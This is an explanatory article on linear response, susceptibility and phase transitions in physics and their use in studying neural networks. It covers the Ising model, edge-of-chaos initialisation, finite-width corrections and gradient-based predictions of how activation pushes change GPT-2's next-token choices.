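# Linear response, susceptibility and phase transitions as tools for understanding neural network decisions

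## Response, soft modes and phase transitions: the physics and its neural network counterparts

Linear response theory is the part of statistical physics that describes how a system reacts to small disturbances. A physicist who cannot see a material's atoms can apply a weak magnetic field or a little heat and infer from the reaction how the parts of the material interact. Since 2025, a growing number of researchers have tried the same method on artificial neural networks, the programs behind language models and image classifiers. A trained network contains millions or billions of numbers that nobody chose individually, but its behaviour often comes down to a choice between two outputs, such as two possible words. These researchers hope that the network's response to small changes will show which parts determine the choice and which small changes would reverse it.

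Neural network researchers borrowed the vocabulary of physics along with the method. Susceptibility, soft mode, order parameter and phase transition have exact meanings for a magnet. Some papers on networks keep those meanings, while others use the terms loosely.

### A magnet in a weak field

The standard teaching example is the Ising model, a magnet reduced to a grid of N spins, each of which points up (+1) or down (−1). Its energy is

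E = −J Σ sᵢsⱼ − h Σ sᵢ

where the first sum runs over neighbouring pairs. The coupling J lowers the energy when neighbours agree, and the external field h lowers it when spins point up. At temperature T, in units of energy, each arrangement of spins occurs with a probability proportional to exp(−E/T), the Boltzmann distribution. Cold magnets therefore spend their time in low-energy arrangements, while in a very hot one all arrangements are about equally likely. The magnetisation M is the sum of all the spins.

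A small field h shifts the average magnetisation ⟨M⟩ in proportion to h. The susceptibility χ is the shift per unit of field, d⟨M⟩/dh at h = 0. We can find χ by applying a small field and measuring the shift, or without a field from the magnetisation's natural fluctuations, because χ = Var(M)/T, where T is the temperature.

The reason is short. The field enters the probabilities only through a factor exp(hM/T), so a small increase dh makes an arrangement more likely, in relative terms, by (M − ⟨M⟩)dh/T. Arrangements with high M gain and those with low M lose. Averaging M with the new probabilities raises ⟨M⟩ by the variance of M times dh/T. Nothing in the argument depends on magnets. For any observable φ, and any push that adds −hF to the energy, the same steps give

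d⟨φ⟩/dh = Cov(φ, F)/T

which is the fluctuation–dissipation theorem in its static form. *Fluctuation-Dissipation* (2008), a review of the subject, derives it by expanding the Boltzmann distribution to first order in the push, and obtains the heat capacity in the same way: the rate at which the average energy rises with temperature is Var(E)/T². Names vary. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) has "fluctuation–susceptibility relation", and *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which applies the formula to networks, has "static fluctuation–response relation", with a remark that the more famous name is a loose one. Friction and dissipation belong to the time-dependent version. Its earliest case is Einstein's account of Brownian motion, in which the jitter of a grain in still water fixes how fast the grain drifts under a steady force.

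Elliott and Murfet (2026) show in *Susceptibilities and Patterning* that such jitter can reveal a system's structure. They simulated a 20 by 20 grid of spins, with a column of dead sites separating the left half from the right except at one gap. They computed the covariance of a single spin on the left with the total magnetisation of each half. At moderate temperatures, the covariance with its own half was more than 25 times the covariance with the other, so one could infer the wall from the covariances alone. In a second layout, with three regions, each test spin had a covariance of 25 to 41 with its own region and 0 to 1 with a region on the far side of a wall.

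The theorem assumes that the system explores the distribution in the formula. In the same simulations, both covariances collapsed at low temperature, although they would be large in equilibrium. The simulated magnet had got stuck with nearly all its spins pointing one way, so the samples recorded only the small fluctuations around that state. Elliott and Murfet note that network researchers are in a similar position when they sample only near one trained set of weights. Sometimes there is effectively no equilibrium. In the model of learning in *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization* (2026), the susceptibility is ill-defined over a range of settings when the model lacks regularisation, the penalty that keeps weights small.

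### From one spin to a phase transition

*More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (Kadanoff, 2009) begins with a single spin in a field h at temperature T. The spin's average value is tanh(h/T), a smooth S-shaped curve from −1 to +1. The slope, which measures the spin's response to a small change in the field, is greatest at h = 0, where it equals 1/T, and falls away on both sides. This peak grows as the temperature drops, even without interactions between spins.

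Neighbours change the result. In the mean-field approximation, which replaces the fluctuating neighbours by their average, a spin with z neighbours feels an effective field h + zJ⟨s⟩, and so

⟨s⟩ = tanh((h + zJ⟨s⟩)/T)

Above the critical temperature Tc = zJ, a weak field then produces a response of 1/(T − Tc) per spin, compared with 1/T for a lone spin. At 10% above Tc, the coupled spins respond eleven times as strongly as independent ones, and at Tc the formula diverges.

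The response diverges only for the uniform pattern, in which all the spins point the same way. If the applied field instead alternates, up on one site and down on the next, each spin's neighbours oppose its response, and the same approximation gives a susceptibility of 1/(T + Tc), which stays small. At ten per cent above Tc, the magnet responds 21 times more strongly to the uniform field than to the alternating one, so the uniform pattern is its soft mode and the alternating pattern is a stiff mode. The University of Edinburgh lecture notes *Phase Transitions and the Ising Model* (2006) show softness as a flat spot in the curve of field against magnetisation, which has zero slope at M = 0 when the temperature is Tc. By the theorem, soft modes also fluctuate the most. That is why searches for soft directions in a network's weights look for low curvature of the loss.

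Below Tc the mean-field equation has two stable solutions even at h = 0, one with most spins up and one with most spins down. The magnetisation is the order parameter, the quantity that distinguishes the phases. At h = 0 it is zero in the disordered phase above Tc and grows continuously from zero as the magnet cools into the ordered phase, which makes this a continuous transition. If the temperature is held below Tc while the field is swept from negative to positive, the magnetisation jumps from one solution to the other, which is a first-order transition. The response diverges only at a continuous transition.

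Strictly speaking, no finite magnet has a sharp phase transition. Kadanoff's argument starts from the sum of exp(−E/T) over all arrangements, from which every average follows. In a finite magnet this is a finite sum of smooth, positive terms, so the sum and its logarithm are smooth, and an average can jump only if the sum is infinite. This was not always obvious. Kadanoff repeats a story that a meeting in 1937 could not agree on whether the sum could explain a sharp transition, so the chairman put it to a vote. *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions* (2011) adds that the general argument for an infinite limit is not a rigorous theorem, and that some theorists work on definitions of phase transitions for finite systems. The mean-field equation gives a sharp transition even for a handful of spins, which Kadanoff counts as a grave failure of the approximation. It also gives the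 wrong transition temperature on a square grid, Tc = 4J instead of the exact value of about 2.27J.

A finite magnet shows a crossover that steepens as the magnet grows. Finite-size scaling tests for a phase transition by measuring how this crossover changes with size. For the two-dimensional Ising model, theory predicts that the peak susceptibility per spin grows as L^(7/4), where L is the side length of the grid, so doubling L multiplies the peak by about 3.4. For independent spins, the peak would not grow with size. A curve at a single size, however steep, is not enough to distinguish a transition from a crossover. A network also has a finite number of weights, so anyone who reports a phase transition in one has to say which quantity grows, such as the width of the layers, the amount of data or the length of the text.

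*Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions* (2026) applies a thorough version of the test to sentences that grow by random rules, with no trained network involved. Its simulations cover system sizes from 16 to 4,096 and compare the magnetisation, the susceptibility and a ratio of moments known as the Binder parameter. All three show a change near the same temperature.

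### What a network computes

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that could come next. It does this through a stack of layers, and at each layer and each position in the text it holds a vector of numbers called the activation. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, every layer reads from a running activation vector, called the residual stream, and adds its result to it. The weights are the numbers that determine what each layer does to its input, and unlike the activations, they stay the same for every input while the network runs.

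Training sets the weights by lowering the loss, which measures how badly the network's predictions fit the data. For a language model, the loss is usually the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. Training takes many small steps, each guided by the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to every weight. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training.

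The softmax function turns the final scores, called logits, into probabilities. A token with logit z receives a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the sampling temperature, which the user sets when generating text. T = 1 leaves the learned distribution unchanged. The formula has the form of a Boltzmann distribution with −z as the energy. It holds for each token given the ones before it, but *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) warns that a whole text does not follow a Boltzmann distribution.

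### The response peak of a two-way choice

Consider two rival tokens and let m be the logit difference, the score of the first minus the score of the second. If the model draws one of the two, it draws the first with probability

p = 1/(1 + exp(−m/T))

This is Kadanoff's lone spin in other units, with m equal to twice the field. The decision flips when m changes sign. The slope of the curve is

dp/dm = p(1 − p)/T

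If we score the choice as 1 for the first token and 0 for the second, its variance is p(1 − p). The response of the choice is this variance divided by the temperature, in agreement with the theorem.

At T = 1, a model with m = 0 is undecided (p = 0.5), and raising m by 0.1 raises p by about 0.025. At m = 4 the model already picks the first token 98 per cent of the time, and the same increase in m raises p by only about 0.002. For any network with a softmax output, the response peaks at m = 0, with a height of 1/(4T), and falls to half that height at m = ±1.76T. Lowering the temperature makes the peak taller and narrower. At T = 0 the model always picks the token with the higher score, so p becomes a step function of m.

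Sweeping the temperature with m fixed also gives a peak. The losing token's energy is higher by m, and the average energy of the choice rises with temperature at the rate m²p(1 − p)/T². This rate, the heat capacity, is close to zero when T is very low or very high, and reaches a maximum of about 0.44 at T ≈ 0.42m. The peak comes from a single choice between two options, although in thermal physics a peak in the heat capacity often marks a phase transition.

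When a push on the activations changes p, the change is approximately the slope of the softmax curve multiplied by the change in m, and only the change in m carries information about the network's interior. An experiment that records p will therefore show strong responses wherever the model is undecided, an effect that recording m removes.

### One word, several quantities

Heat makes a magnet fluctuate, but a trained network with fixed weights has no fluctuations because the same input always gives the same logits. Each line of research therefore has to introduce a source of variation or do without the fluctuation-dissipation theorem.

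*Structural Inference* (2025), which brought susceptibilities to the interpretation of language models, varies the weights. Its system is a posterior, a probability distribution that favours low-loss weights near the trained ones. A change in the data mix takes the place of the field, and the theorem equates the response with a covariance under the posterior. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) applies the same construction to networks that learn from a physical system, where the data distribution often has a natural parameter to vary.

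In *Transformer Field Theory*, Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026) keep the weights fixed and add a small vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer and position. They predict the resulting change in the logit difference from its gradient at that layer and position. Their response is a sensitivity, meaning a derivative in one network. There are no fluctuations because there is no distribution to average over.

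"Susceptibility" has a third and a fourth meaning for untrained networks with random weights. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) defines a parallel susceptibility, the factor by which a small deviation in the size of a signal grows from one layer to the next, and a perpendicular susceptibility, the corresponding factor for the distance between two signals of equal size. Both equal 1 at the critical point. *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* (2026) reports such a point in networks that mix two kinds of neuron. In *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (2025), the "σ_w-susceptibility" is instead the response of the signal's strength to the variance of the weights. It diverges at the critical point, so the criterion of 1 does not apply to it.

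In work on generated text, the randomness comes from sampling. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) treats a text's negative log probability at temperature T = 1 as its energy and looks for peaks in the heat capacity. *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025) tracks a different energy as the sampling temperature rises. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (De Nobili, 2026) places copies of one language model on a grid, where each answers yes or no after seeing its neighbours' answers.

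Studies of training usually observe the network without perturbing it. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a network of 3.6 million weights on Shakespeare and proposed the coherence of its words as an order parameter. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) constructs an order parameter for the prediction of a single token and tracks it through fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model.

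| Line of work | System | Field | Observable | Temperature | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ising magnet | Spins | Magnetic field h | Magnetisation M | T | Susceptibility d⟨M⟩/dh |
| Nearby weights (*Structural Inference*; Elliott and Murfet) | Weights under a posterior | Change in the data distribution | Loss on one sample, or loss tied to one component | 1/(nβ): n data points, β a chosen constant | Susceptibility: change in a posterior average, divided by nβ |
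| Activations (Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez) | One run of one fixed network | Vector added to the residual stream | Logit difference | None | Sensitivity: a gradient |
| Random networks, layer by layer (*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*) | Signals in an untrained network | Small change in a signal | The same change one layer later | None; the spread of the initial weights is the control parameter | Parallel and perpendicular susceptibility, critical at 1 |
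| Random networks, steady signal (*Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains*) | Signals after very many layers | Variance of the weights | Signal strength | None | σ_w-susceptibility, divergent at the critical point |
| Generated text (*Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*) | Sampled tokens | None; temperature itself varies | −log P of the text at T = 1 | Sampling temperature | Heat capacity |
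| Grid of language models (De Nobili) | Yes/no answers | The model's own bias towards one answer | Average answer | Sampling temperature | Susceptibility: variance of the average answer, times N/T |
| Training (Hong and Hong) | A network as it learns | None | Coherence of generated words | None; the training step is the control parameter | None; only an order parameter |

### Four questions for any claim

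In a magnet, the energy function determines which field goes with which observable, but neural networks rarely have anything that fixes the definitions of these quantities so firmly. The "softest" direction in activation space depends on how one measures length there, and a posterior depends on β and on how closely the sampling stays near the trained weights. Nearly any number that changes can serve as an order parameter. The choice of score matters especially for sudden changes. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, whose critique Hong and Hong summarise, argued that a pass-or-fail score can make a smooth improvement look sudden.

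A susceptibility should predict the effects of interventions that were not used to fit it, as it does in a magnet, where fluctuations measured with the field off predict the response with the field on. Hitchcock and colleagues come close to this standard. They used susceptibilities to predict the conditions under which particular input features are most informative, then confirmed the prediction by experiment. But a correct posterior average can still be a poor guide to real training. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) distinguishes an average over nearby weights from a network's response when its training continues, and begins by measuring whether that response is reproducible from one continuation to the next.

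One check on a proposed mechanism is whether the effect disappears in a null model, a comparison system without that mechanism. In *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) reports a result that this check overturned. A language model repeatedly replaced each token on a ring, given the tokens beside it. The ring froze at a temperature between 0.4343 and 0.4391, with exponents that matched directed percolation, a well-studied class of transitions. The frozen ring was full of line breaks. Adding one token that marks the beginning of a text cut the frozen share from 74.4 to 24.1 per cent, and models built for filling gaps showed no transition. Vera Zúñiga had first thought the effect was a property of language models, but concluded that it came from the procedure. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical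 Languages* (2026) applies a similar check to text statistics, using an artificial language in place of a trained model.

De Nobili's grid shows that even a matching exponent can be misleading. For phi4-mini, one of three models, the peak susceptibility grew with the size of the grid with an exponent of 1.75 ± 0.13, consistent with the Ising value of 7/4. But De Nobili also fitted the log-odds of each answer to a bias plus a coupling to the neighbours, a form that is exact for Ising spins, and found a coupling close to zero. The copies hardly influenced one another, but they shared a strong bias that faded over a narrow range of temperature. De Nobili calls the match a coincidence. That seems right about Ising physics, but it doesn't explain why the peak grew with the grid, which it should not do if the copies were independent. Either the fit missed some dependence between them or differences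 between runs inflated the variance, and results from grids with sides of only 10 to 24 don't rule out either explanation.

Some of these results may reduce to existing gradient methods or to the shape of the softmax curve. Elliott and Murfet prove that when the loss has a single minimum that curves upwards in every direction, the susceptibility agrees to leading order with the influence function, an older statistical tool built from gradients and curvature. The susceptibility, which is a covariance, has an advantage where some directions are flat, because the influence function then requires inverting a matrix that has no inverse. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez acknowledge that the discrete version of their first-order formula is attribution patching, an existing gradient method. In *Phantom Transitions*, the order parameter still jumped when the token embeddings, the vectors that represent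 the vocabulary, stayed frozen, which locates the jumps in the softmax readout. The logistic curve alone can produce a jump there. For example, at T = 1, a training step that moves m from −3 to 3 takes p from 0.05 to 0.95.

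## Wide random networks: a transition derived by calculation

A network's weights start as random numbers, and whoever trains it chooses their typical size. A bad choice can leave a very deep network unable to learn anything. For wide networks of a simple design, the boundary between order and chaos follows from the network's equations, so it is a phase transition in the strict sense. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) derived this boundary for signals travelling through the layers, and *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) used it to make a prediction about training.

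### From one layer to the next

Take a network with N neurons in every layer, where each neuron receives input from all the neurons in the layer below. The total input to neuron i is

zᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ φ(zⱼ) + bᵢ

where the zⱼ on the right belong to the layer below. The activation function φ is usually tanh, an S-shaped curve that is steepest at zero and flattens out at −1 and +1. Each weight Wᵢⱼ comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance σ_w²/N, and each bias bᵢ from one with variance σ_b². These two variances are the control parameters.

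Let q be the average of z² over the neurons of a layer, a measure of the signal's size. If we hold the layer below fixed, zᵢ is a sum of independent Gaussian terms and is therefore Gaussian itself. Its variance is σ_w² times the average of φ(zⱼ)² over the layer below, plus σ_b². In a very wide layer, this average over neurons is practically the same as an average over a Gaussian variable of variance q, which gives

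qₗ₊₁ = σ_w² ⟨φ(√qₗ ζ)²⟩ + σ_b²

where l counts the layers, ζ is a Gaussian variable with variance 1 and the brackets denote the average over it. This is a mean-field approximation like Kadanoff's for spins. A spin has only a handful of neighbours, but a neuron here has N inputs, so the approximation becomes exact as N goes to infinity. In simulations with 1,000 neurons per layer, Poole and colleagues found that q often reached its steady value q* within four layers.

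Now send two almost identical inputs through the same network. The biases cancel in the difference, and where the inputs to neuron j differ by a small δⱼ, its outputs differ by about φ′(zⱼ)δⱼ. The calculation for q then carries over, and each layer multiplies the average squared difference by

χ₁ = σ_w² ⟨φ′(√q* ζ)²⟩

*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* calls χ₁ the perpendicular susceptibility. Over 20 layers, the squared difference shrinks to about 0.12 of its initial value if χ₁ = 0.9 and grows about 6.7-fold if χ₁ = 1.1, as long as it remains small.

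When χ₁ is below 1, the network is in its ordered phase, where all inputs end up looking the same. When χ₁ is above 1, it is in its chaotic phase, where even similar inputs drift apart until their correlation settles at a value that doesn't depend on how similar they were at the start. Deep layers therefore lose information about the similarity between inputs in both phases. Small differences keep their size only on the boundary χ₁ = 1, the "edge of chaos". For tanh without biases, the boundary is at σ_w² = 1. Biases keep the signal large enough to reach the flat parts of tanh, which lowers the average slope, so the weights have to be larger to compensate. At σ_b² = 0.09, the critical σ_w² is about 1.95.

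*Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (Tamai, Okubo and colleagues, 2023) describes the transition as an absorbing phase transition, with depth as time and one minus the correlation of two inputs as the order parameter. The order parameter is zero in the ordered phase and grows linearly beyond the critical point. The ordered state is "absorbing" because two signals that become identical can never separate again, just as an extinct population cannot recover. After rescaling, the curves for several activation functions coincide, as expected if the functions share a universality class. In simulations of convolutional networks, where each neuron receives input from only a small patch of the layer below, the exponents were instead those of directed percolation.

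### The depth scale and what it predicts

In the ordered phase, the difference decays over a characteristic number of layers,

ξ = −1/ln χ₁

which is about 9.5 layers for χ₁ = 0.9 and about 100 for χ₁ = 0.99, and diverges at χ₁ = 1. Schoenholz and colleagues use a second formula in the chaotic phase, because there the correlation approaches a value below 1. The same χ₁ also governs the gradients that guide training. They travel backwards through the same weights and slopes, so their squared size changes by a factor of χ₁ per layer. Gradients vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one, as Schoenholz and colleagues confirmed in networks of 240 layers.

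Schoenholz and colleagues predicted that a network much deeper than ξ cannot learn, since its top layers receive almost no information about the inputs. To test this, they trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), with σ_b² = 0.05 and σ_w² between 1 and 4. Training succeeded up to a depth of about 6ξ on both datasets, with two training algorithms and for different training times. At χ₁ = 0.9, this would allow about 57 layers. The theory gives ξ, but they estimated the factor of six from the results and could not explain it.

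Dropout, a training method that randomly disables neurons, provided a more demanding test. Two copies of the same input pass through different sets of neurons and no longer match, so the ordered state cannot exist and ξ stays finite for every σ_w². Disabling as little as 1% of the neurons limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers. Gradient size can still be stable with dropout, so the experiment could distinguish the two depth scales. The trainable depth followed the scale for correlations between inputs, as the theory had predicted, and gradient size alone would not have revealed this limit.

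Schoenholz and colleagues measured whether networks could fit their training data, which does not show how well they perform on new data. Tamai and colleagues conclude from their analysis of training that tuning a network to the boundary is necessary but not sufficient for the best performance on new data.

### Biases and finite width

*Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* reports a later experiment in which tanh networks with 300 layers of 300 neurons each were trained on 25,600 MNIST images for ten passes. With small biases, training succeeded in a band of σ_w² that began close to 1. Larger biases narrowed the band and moved it to higher σ_w², until at σ_b² ≈ 0.006 the networks did not learn at all. The edge of chaos continues to larger σ_b², and ξ diverges all along it, so ξ alone cannot explain the failure.

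The proposed explanation is the σ_w-susceptibility, which concerns the strength of one signal rather than the difference between two. Without biases, the recursion for q gives a steady signal of zero below σ_w² = 1 and, just above it, q* ≈ ½(1 − 1/σ_w²). The signal strength √q* is therefore itself an order parameter, and its slope d√q*/dσ_w² diverges as (σ_w² − 1)^(−1/2). Biases act like a magnetic field in that they keep the signal from dying out and turn the divergence into a finite peak, which flattens as σ_b² grows. On MNIST, the peak's position had a correlation of 0.98 with the onset of successful training, and the logarithm of its height had a correlation of 0.83 with the width of the band.

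The first correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the edge of chaos also moves to higher σ_w² as the biases grow and might correlate with the onset about as well. The fading of the peak is better evidence, but the networks trained for only 2,000 steps. Schoenholz and colleagues, who trained for up to 14,000 steps on MNIST, reported that networks could learn at σ_b² = 0.05, eight times the level at which these failed. The peak may also fade for another reason. Small differences keep their size on the edge of chaos, but larger ones shrink because tanh is curved, and they shrink faster when biases make the signal larger. Over 300 layers, that may erase the differences between digits.

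With biases set to zero, the band of successful training widened as the layers grew from 200 to 600 neurons, and its lower end moved closer to σ_w² = 1. This is the expected direction if the infinitely wide network has a sharp transition. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, calculates the size of the effect. In a finite layer, the average over neurons fluctuates, so each layer multiplies the squared difference by a slightly random factor. If the factor is 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, the average over many networks stays the same. But a typical network gets about equal numbers of each, and because 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, its squared difference shrinks by one per cent every two layers.

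Typical networks therefore need a larger σ_w² than the infinite-width theory predicts. For tanh at σ_b² = 0.05, the shift is about 8/N. Without biases it is larger, and the critical σ_w² is 1.31 at width 64 and 1.13 at width 256. Simulations at σ_b² = 0.05 and 0.20 agreed with the formula within their statistical error for widths of 256 and above. Caesar repeated them with random rotations as weights, which preserve lengths and so remove one source of fluctuation. The shift fell to about a quarter of its previous size, but it was 13 to 18 per cent below the calculated value, for reasons Caesar has not found.

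The correction is large in narrow, deep networks. With 64 neurons per layer and σ_b² = 0.05, the squared size of the gradient in the median network falls to 8 per cent of its starting value after travelling back through 96 layers on the uncorrected boundary, but only to 83 per cent on the corrected one. Caesar used these results to build a rule for choosing the initial weights. On MNIST and a similar set of clothing images, networks 64 neurons wide reached a higher accuracy with this rule than with the standard rules at their default settings. The gain was slight in shallow networks but large in deep ones, where most of the standard rules failed.

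### A critical step size

Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, extend the calculation from the initial weights to the first steps of training. Their solvable case is a single layer without an activation function, the "student", which has D inputs and N outputs and learns to imitate a "teacher". The teacher's weight matrix W* = uvᵀ reacts to one input direction v and always answers in one output direction u. With unlimited random data, a gradient step of size ε changes the student's weights W to

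(1 − ε)W + εW*

The step shrinks the random weights and adds some of the teacher's signal. Whether the signal stands out depends on the eigenvalues of WWᵀ, which for a large random matrix fill a band with a sharp upper edge. A weak signal leaves the band intact, and the leading eigenvector still points in a random direction. A stronger one pushes a single eigenvalue out of the band, and its eigenvector turns towards u. Mathematicians call this the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition. It occurs after one step if ε exceeds

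ε_c = a/(1 + a), with a = (N/D)^(1/4) σ_w

For N/D = 0.5 and σ_w = 1, ε_c is about 0.46. The order parameter is the squared overlap between the leading eigenvector and u. In the limit of large matrices, this overlap is zero below ε_c.

In a finite matrix the overlap rises smoothly, so Park and colleagues located the threshold with the Binder cumulant. For an order parameter m it is

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²)

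In a disordered magnet, m fluctuates around zero with a Gaussian distribution, so ⟨m⁴⟩ = 3⟨m²⟩² and U = 0. In an ordered magnet, m has a nearly fixed magnitude, so ⟨m⁴⟩ ≈ ⟨m²⟩² and U ≈ 2/3. Larger systems come closer to these limits on either side of the transition. Curves of U for different sizes therefore cross near the critical point, and we can find the crossing without knowing any exponent. Park and colleagues use the squared overlap as m, which changes the disordered limit, but the same method applies. Their curves for N = 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 crossed at the calculated ε_c.

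The crossing confirms the calculation for the model used to derive it. Even in that model, a step size below ε_c only delays learning, because the random weights shrink with every step. The signal emerges at the sixth step for ε = 0.1 and at the 61st for ε = 0.01, according to the formula for later steps. For networks with activation functions or several layers, the calculation mainly covers the first step and the first layer.

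Park and colleagues also trained a network with one hidden layer to estimate people's ages from photographs. It performed well only in a limited region of step sizes and initial variances. In that region, networks with different random starts developed similar leading directions in their first layer. This resembles the phase diagram of the solvable model, but Park and colleagues did not compare networks of different sizes, so it does not establish a phase transition. The transition in the solvable model also differs from jumps in the loss during training, because its control parameters are set before training begins.

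### Average directions and particular decisions

χ₁ is an average over random weights and random directions, and it can hide large differences between directions. At the critical point without biases, the signal is so small that tanh is practically a straight line and a layer acts as a random matrix. The formula for the edge of the eigenvalue band then shows that a wide layer stretches the squared length of some directions almost fourfold and shrinks others almost to nothing, although the average factor is exactly 1. Which directions are which depends on the individual weights, and these do not appear in the theory.

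A difference between two signals can grow through every layer without changing the logit difference, so a strong response does not necessarily mean a changed decision. To find the direction in which a particular decision is fragile, one must measure the gradient of that logit difference, or the effect of perturbing the activations directly, in the trained network itself.

Poole and colleagues studied decisions in random networks by attaching a simple two-way classifier to the last layer and tracing its boundary back to the input. The boundary is flat in the last layer, but some of its curvatures in input space grew exponentially with the number of layers. The shortest path across a strongly curved boundary points in different directions for different inputs, so a direction that flips one decision may not flip another.

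Training moves the weights away from the distribution that these formulas assume. According to *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains*, trained networks are not expected to stay near the critical point. Poole and colleagues suggest using random networks as a null model for trained ones. If a trained network responds to a push much more strongly than a random network with the same variances, the calculation can at least rule out weight size as the explanation.

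## Small pushes on activations: predicting how a decision moves

To find where a trained network's decision is fragile, run the network on a prompt, choose a layer and a token position, and let h be the residual-stream vector there. The later layers compute the logit difference m between two rival tokens from h and from the activations at the other positions, which we hold fixed. The gradient

a = ∂m/∂h

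is the sensitivity at that layer and position. If we add a push εJ to h, where J is a direction of length 1 and ε is the size of the push, the logit difference changes by approximately

δm ≈ ε a·J

Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives a at every layer and position in a single backward pass. This is enough to predict the effect of every small push, whereas measuring the effects takes a separate run for each push.

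Suppose m = 2, so the model prefers the first token, and a has length 0.5. A push along −a lowers m by 0.5 per unit of length, so m reaches zero at length 4, and a longer push flips the decision. In general, the shortest push predicted to bring m to zero has length |m|/|a|.

A push in a random direction is far less effective. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 language model, has 768 numbers in each residual-stream vector, so the component of a random unit vector along any given direction is typically about 1/√768, or 0.036. Half of all random directions move m the wrong way, and a push along a typical direction from the other half must have a length of about 4/0.036 ≈ 111.

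The formula uses the slope at the starting point. The slope may be different a hundred units away, where a network may have plateaus and thresholds, so the figure of 111 is not a reliable forecast. Even the figure of 4 holds only if the response stays linear that far, which needs to be tested experimentally.

### Tests of linearity in GPT-2

Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez ran such experiments for *Transformer Field Theory*, published in May 2026. They describe the residual stream as a field that extends over layers and token positions. They call a push a "source" and the values of a at all layers and positions the "sensitivity field". Their main prompt was a list of countries and capitals ending in "The capital of Spain is", and m was usually the logit of "Madrid" minus that of "London".

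They first pushed the last token's vector at layer 7 along two directions separately and then along their sum, over a range of sizes. A linear system responds in proportion to the push, and its response to the sum equals the sum of the two responses (superposition). Relative departures from both rules stayed mostly below 0.2, a visual reference line that does not come from the theory. The slope in the proportionality test came from the smallest pushes in the same sweep, so the test shows that the response is nearly proportional to the push, but not that the gradient predicts the slope.

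For the second test, which checked the slope, they computed a on the undisturbed run and compared ε a·J with the measured change for many sites, directions and push sizes. The pooled points cluster around the line of equality. At individual sites the match ranges from close to poor, and some responses are strongly curved.

Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez use Green functions to follow a push through the network. In physics, a Green function gives the response at one place to a unit push at another. Here it is a matrix G, the derivative of the residual stream at a later site with respect to the residual stream at an earlier one. A small push εJ at the earlier site moves the later vector by about εGJ. For GPT-2 small and a 100-token prompt, the full set of these matrices would have nearly a trillion entries, so the researchers computed slices for single pairs of sites.

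The slice between neighbouring layers at the same token is mostly diagonal, as we would expect when each layer only adds to the residual stream. The effects of a push were strongest near its source and spread to later tokens through attention. In a repetitive prompt, the displacements repeated with the same period as the text.

Linear responses also compose, so we can find the effect of an early push on a late layer by first computing the displacement at a layer in between. To test this, they added the displacement at an intermediate layer to a fresh run and compared the later layers with those in the run that had the early push. The error was small for pushes of moderate size and grew for large ones. But the later layers receive only the residual stream, so inserting the complete displacement at every position would reproduce the original response exactly, however nonlinear the network.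 Apart from rounding, an error can arise only when the inserted displacement is a first-order estimate, as it is in their linear version. The test then measures how linear the response is up to the intermediate layer, which adds little to the earlier results.

Their last experiment used 20 pairs of prompts, such as "The capital of Spain is" and "The capital of France is". For each pair, they took the difference between the two residual-stream vectors at the last token and added a multiple of it to the run on the first prompt. The observable was now the logit of the second capital minus that of the first. In GPT-2 small, the gradient predicted the change well for most pairs, with a small median relative error. Adding the full difference usually made the second capital the top-ranked token in the vocabulary or close to it, and the effect was stronger in GPT-2 medium. Control directions generally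 had weaker and less consistent effects.

These predictions were for pushes at layer 10 of GPT-2 small, whose last layer is 11, so only one more layer and the final readout could make the output respond nonlinearly. A full-sized push also replaces the first prompt's vector with the second's, and after the last layer this replacement would reproduce the second prompt's output exactly. In both models, the same kind of push had little effect in early layers and became effective only near the end. The two vectors probably hardly differ in early layers because the last token, "is", has received little information about the country by then.

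Two ideas in *Transformer Field Theory* are still proposals. One is to start from a desired change in the output and calculate the site and push that would produce it. As in the distance-to-flip example, the shortest push at a single site moves the activation along a by the desired change in m divided by |a|. The general problem is to choose among all sites, with limits on how many the solution may use. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez give equations for this problem but do not solve them for a network.

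The other proposal is to find good intervention sites in a larger model by matching them to sites in a small model that have similar incoming and outgoing responses. This would also require some measurements in the larger model. The only support so far is that the effect of the capital-city pushes rises at a similar relative depth in GPT-2 small and medium.

### What the field language adds to attribution patching

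Researchers who study the mechanisms inside language models already use the first-order formula above. Their standard experiment, activation patching, replaces one component's activation with its value from a different prompt and measures the change in the output. This takes a separate run for every component, so they often estimate the change by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the two activations. This estimate, called attribution patching, is the first-order formula with εJ set to that difference.

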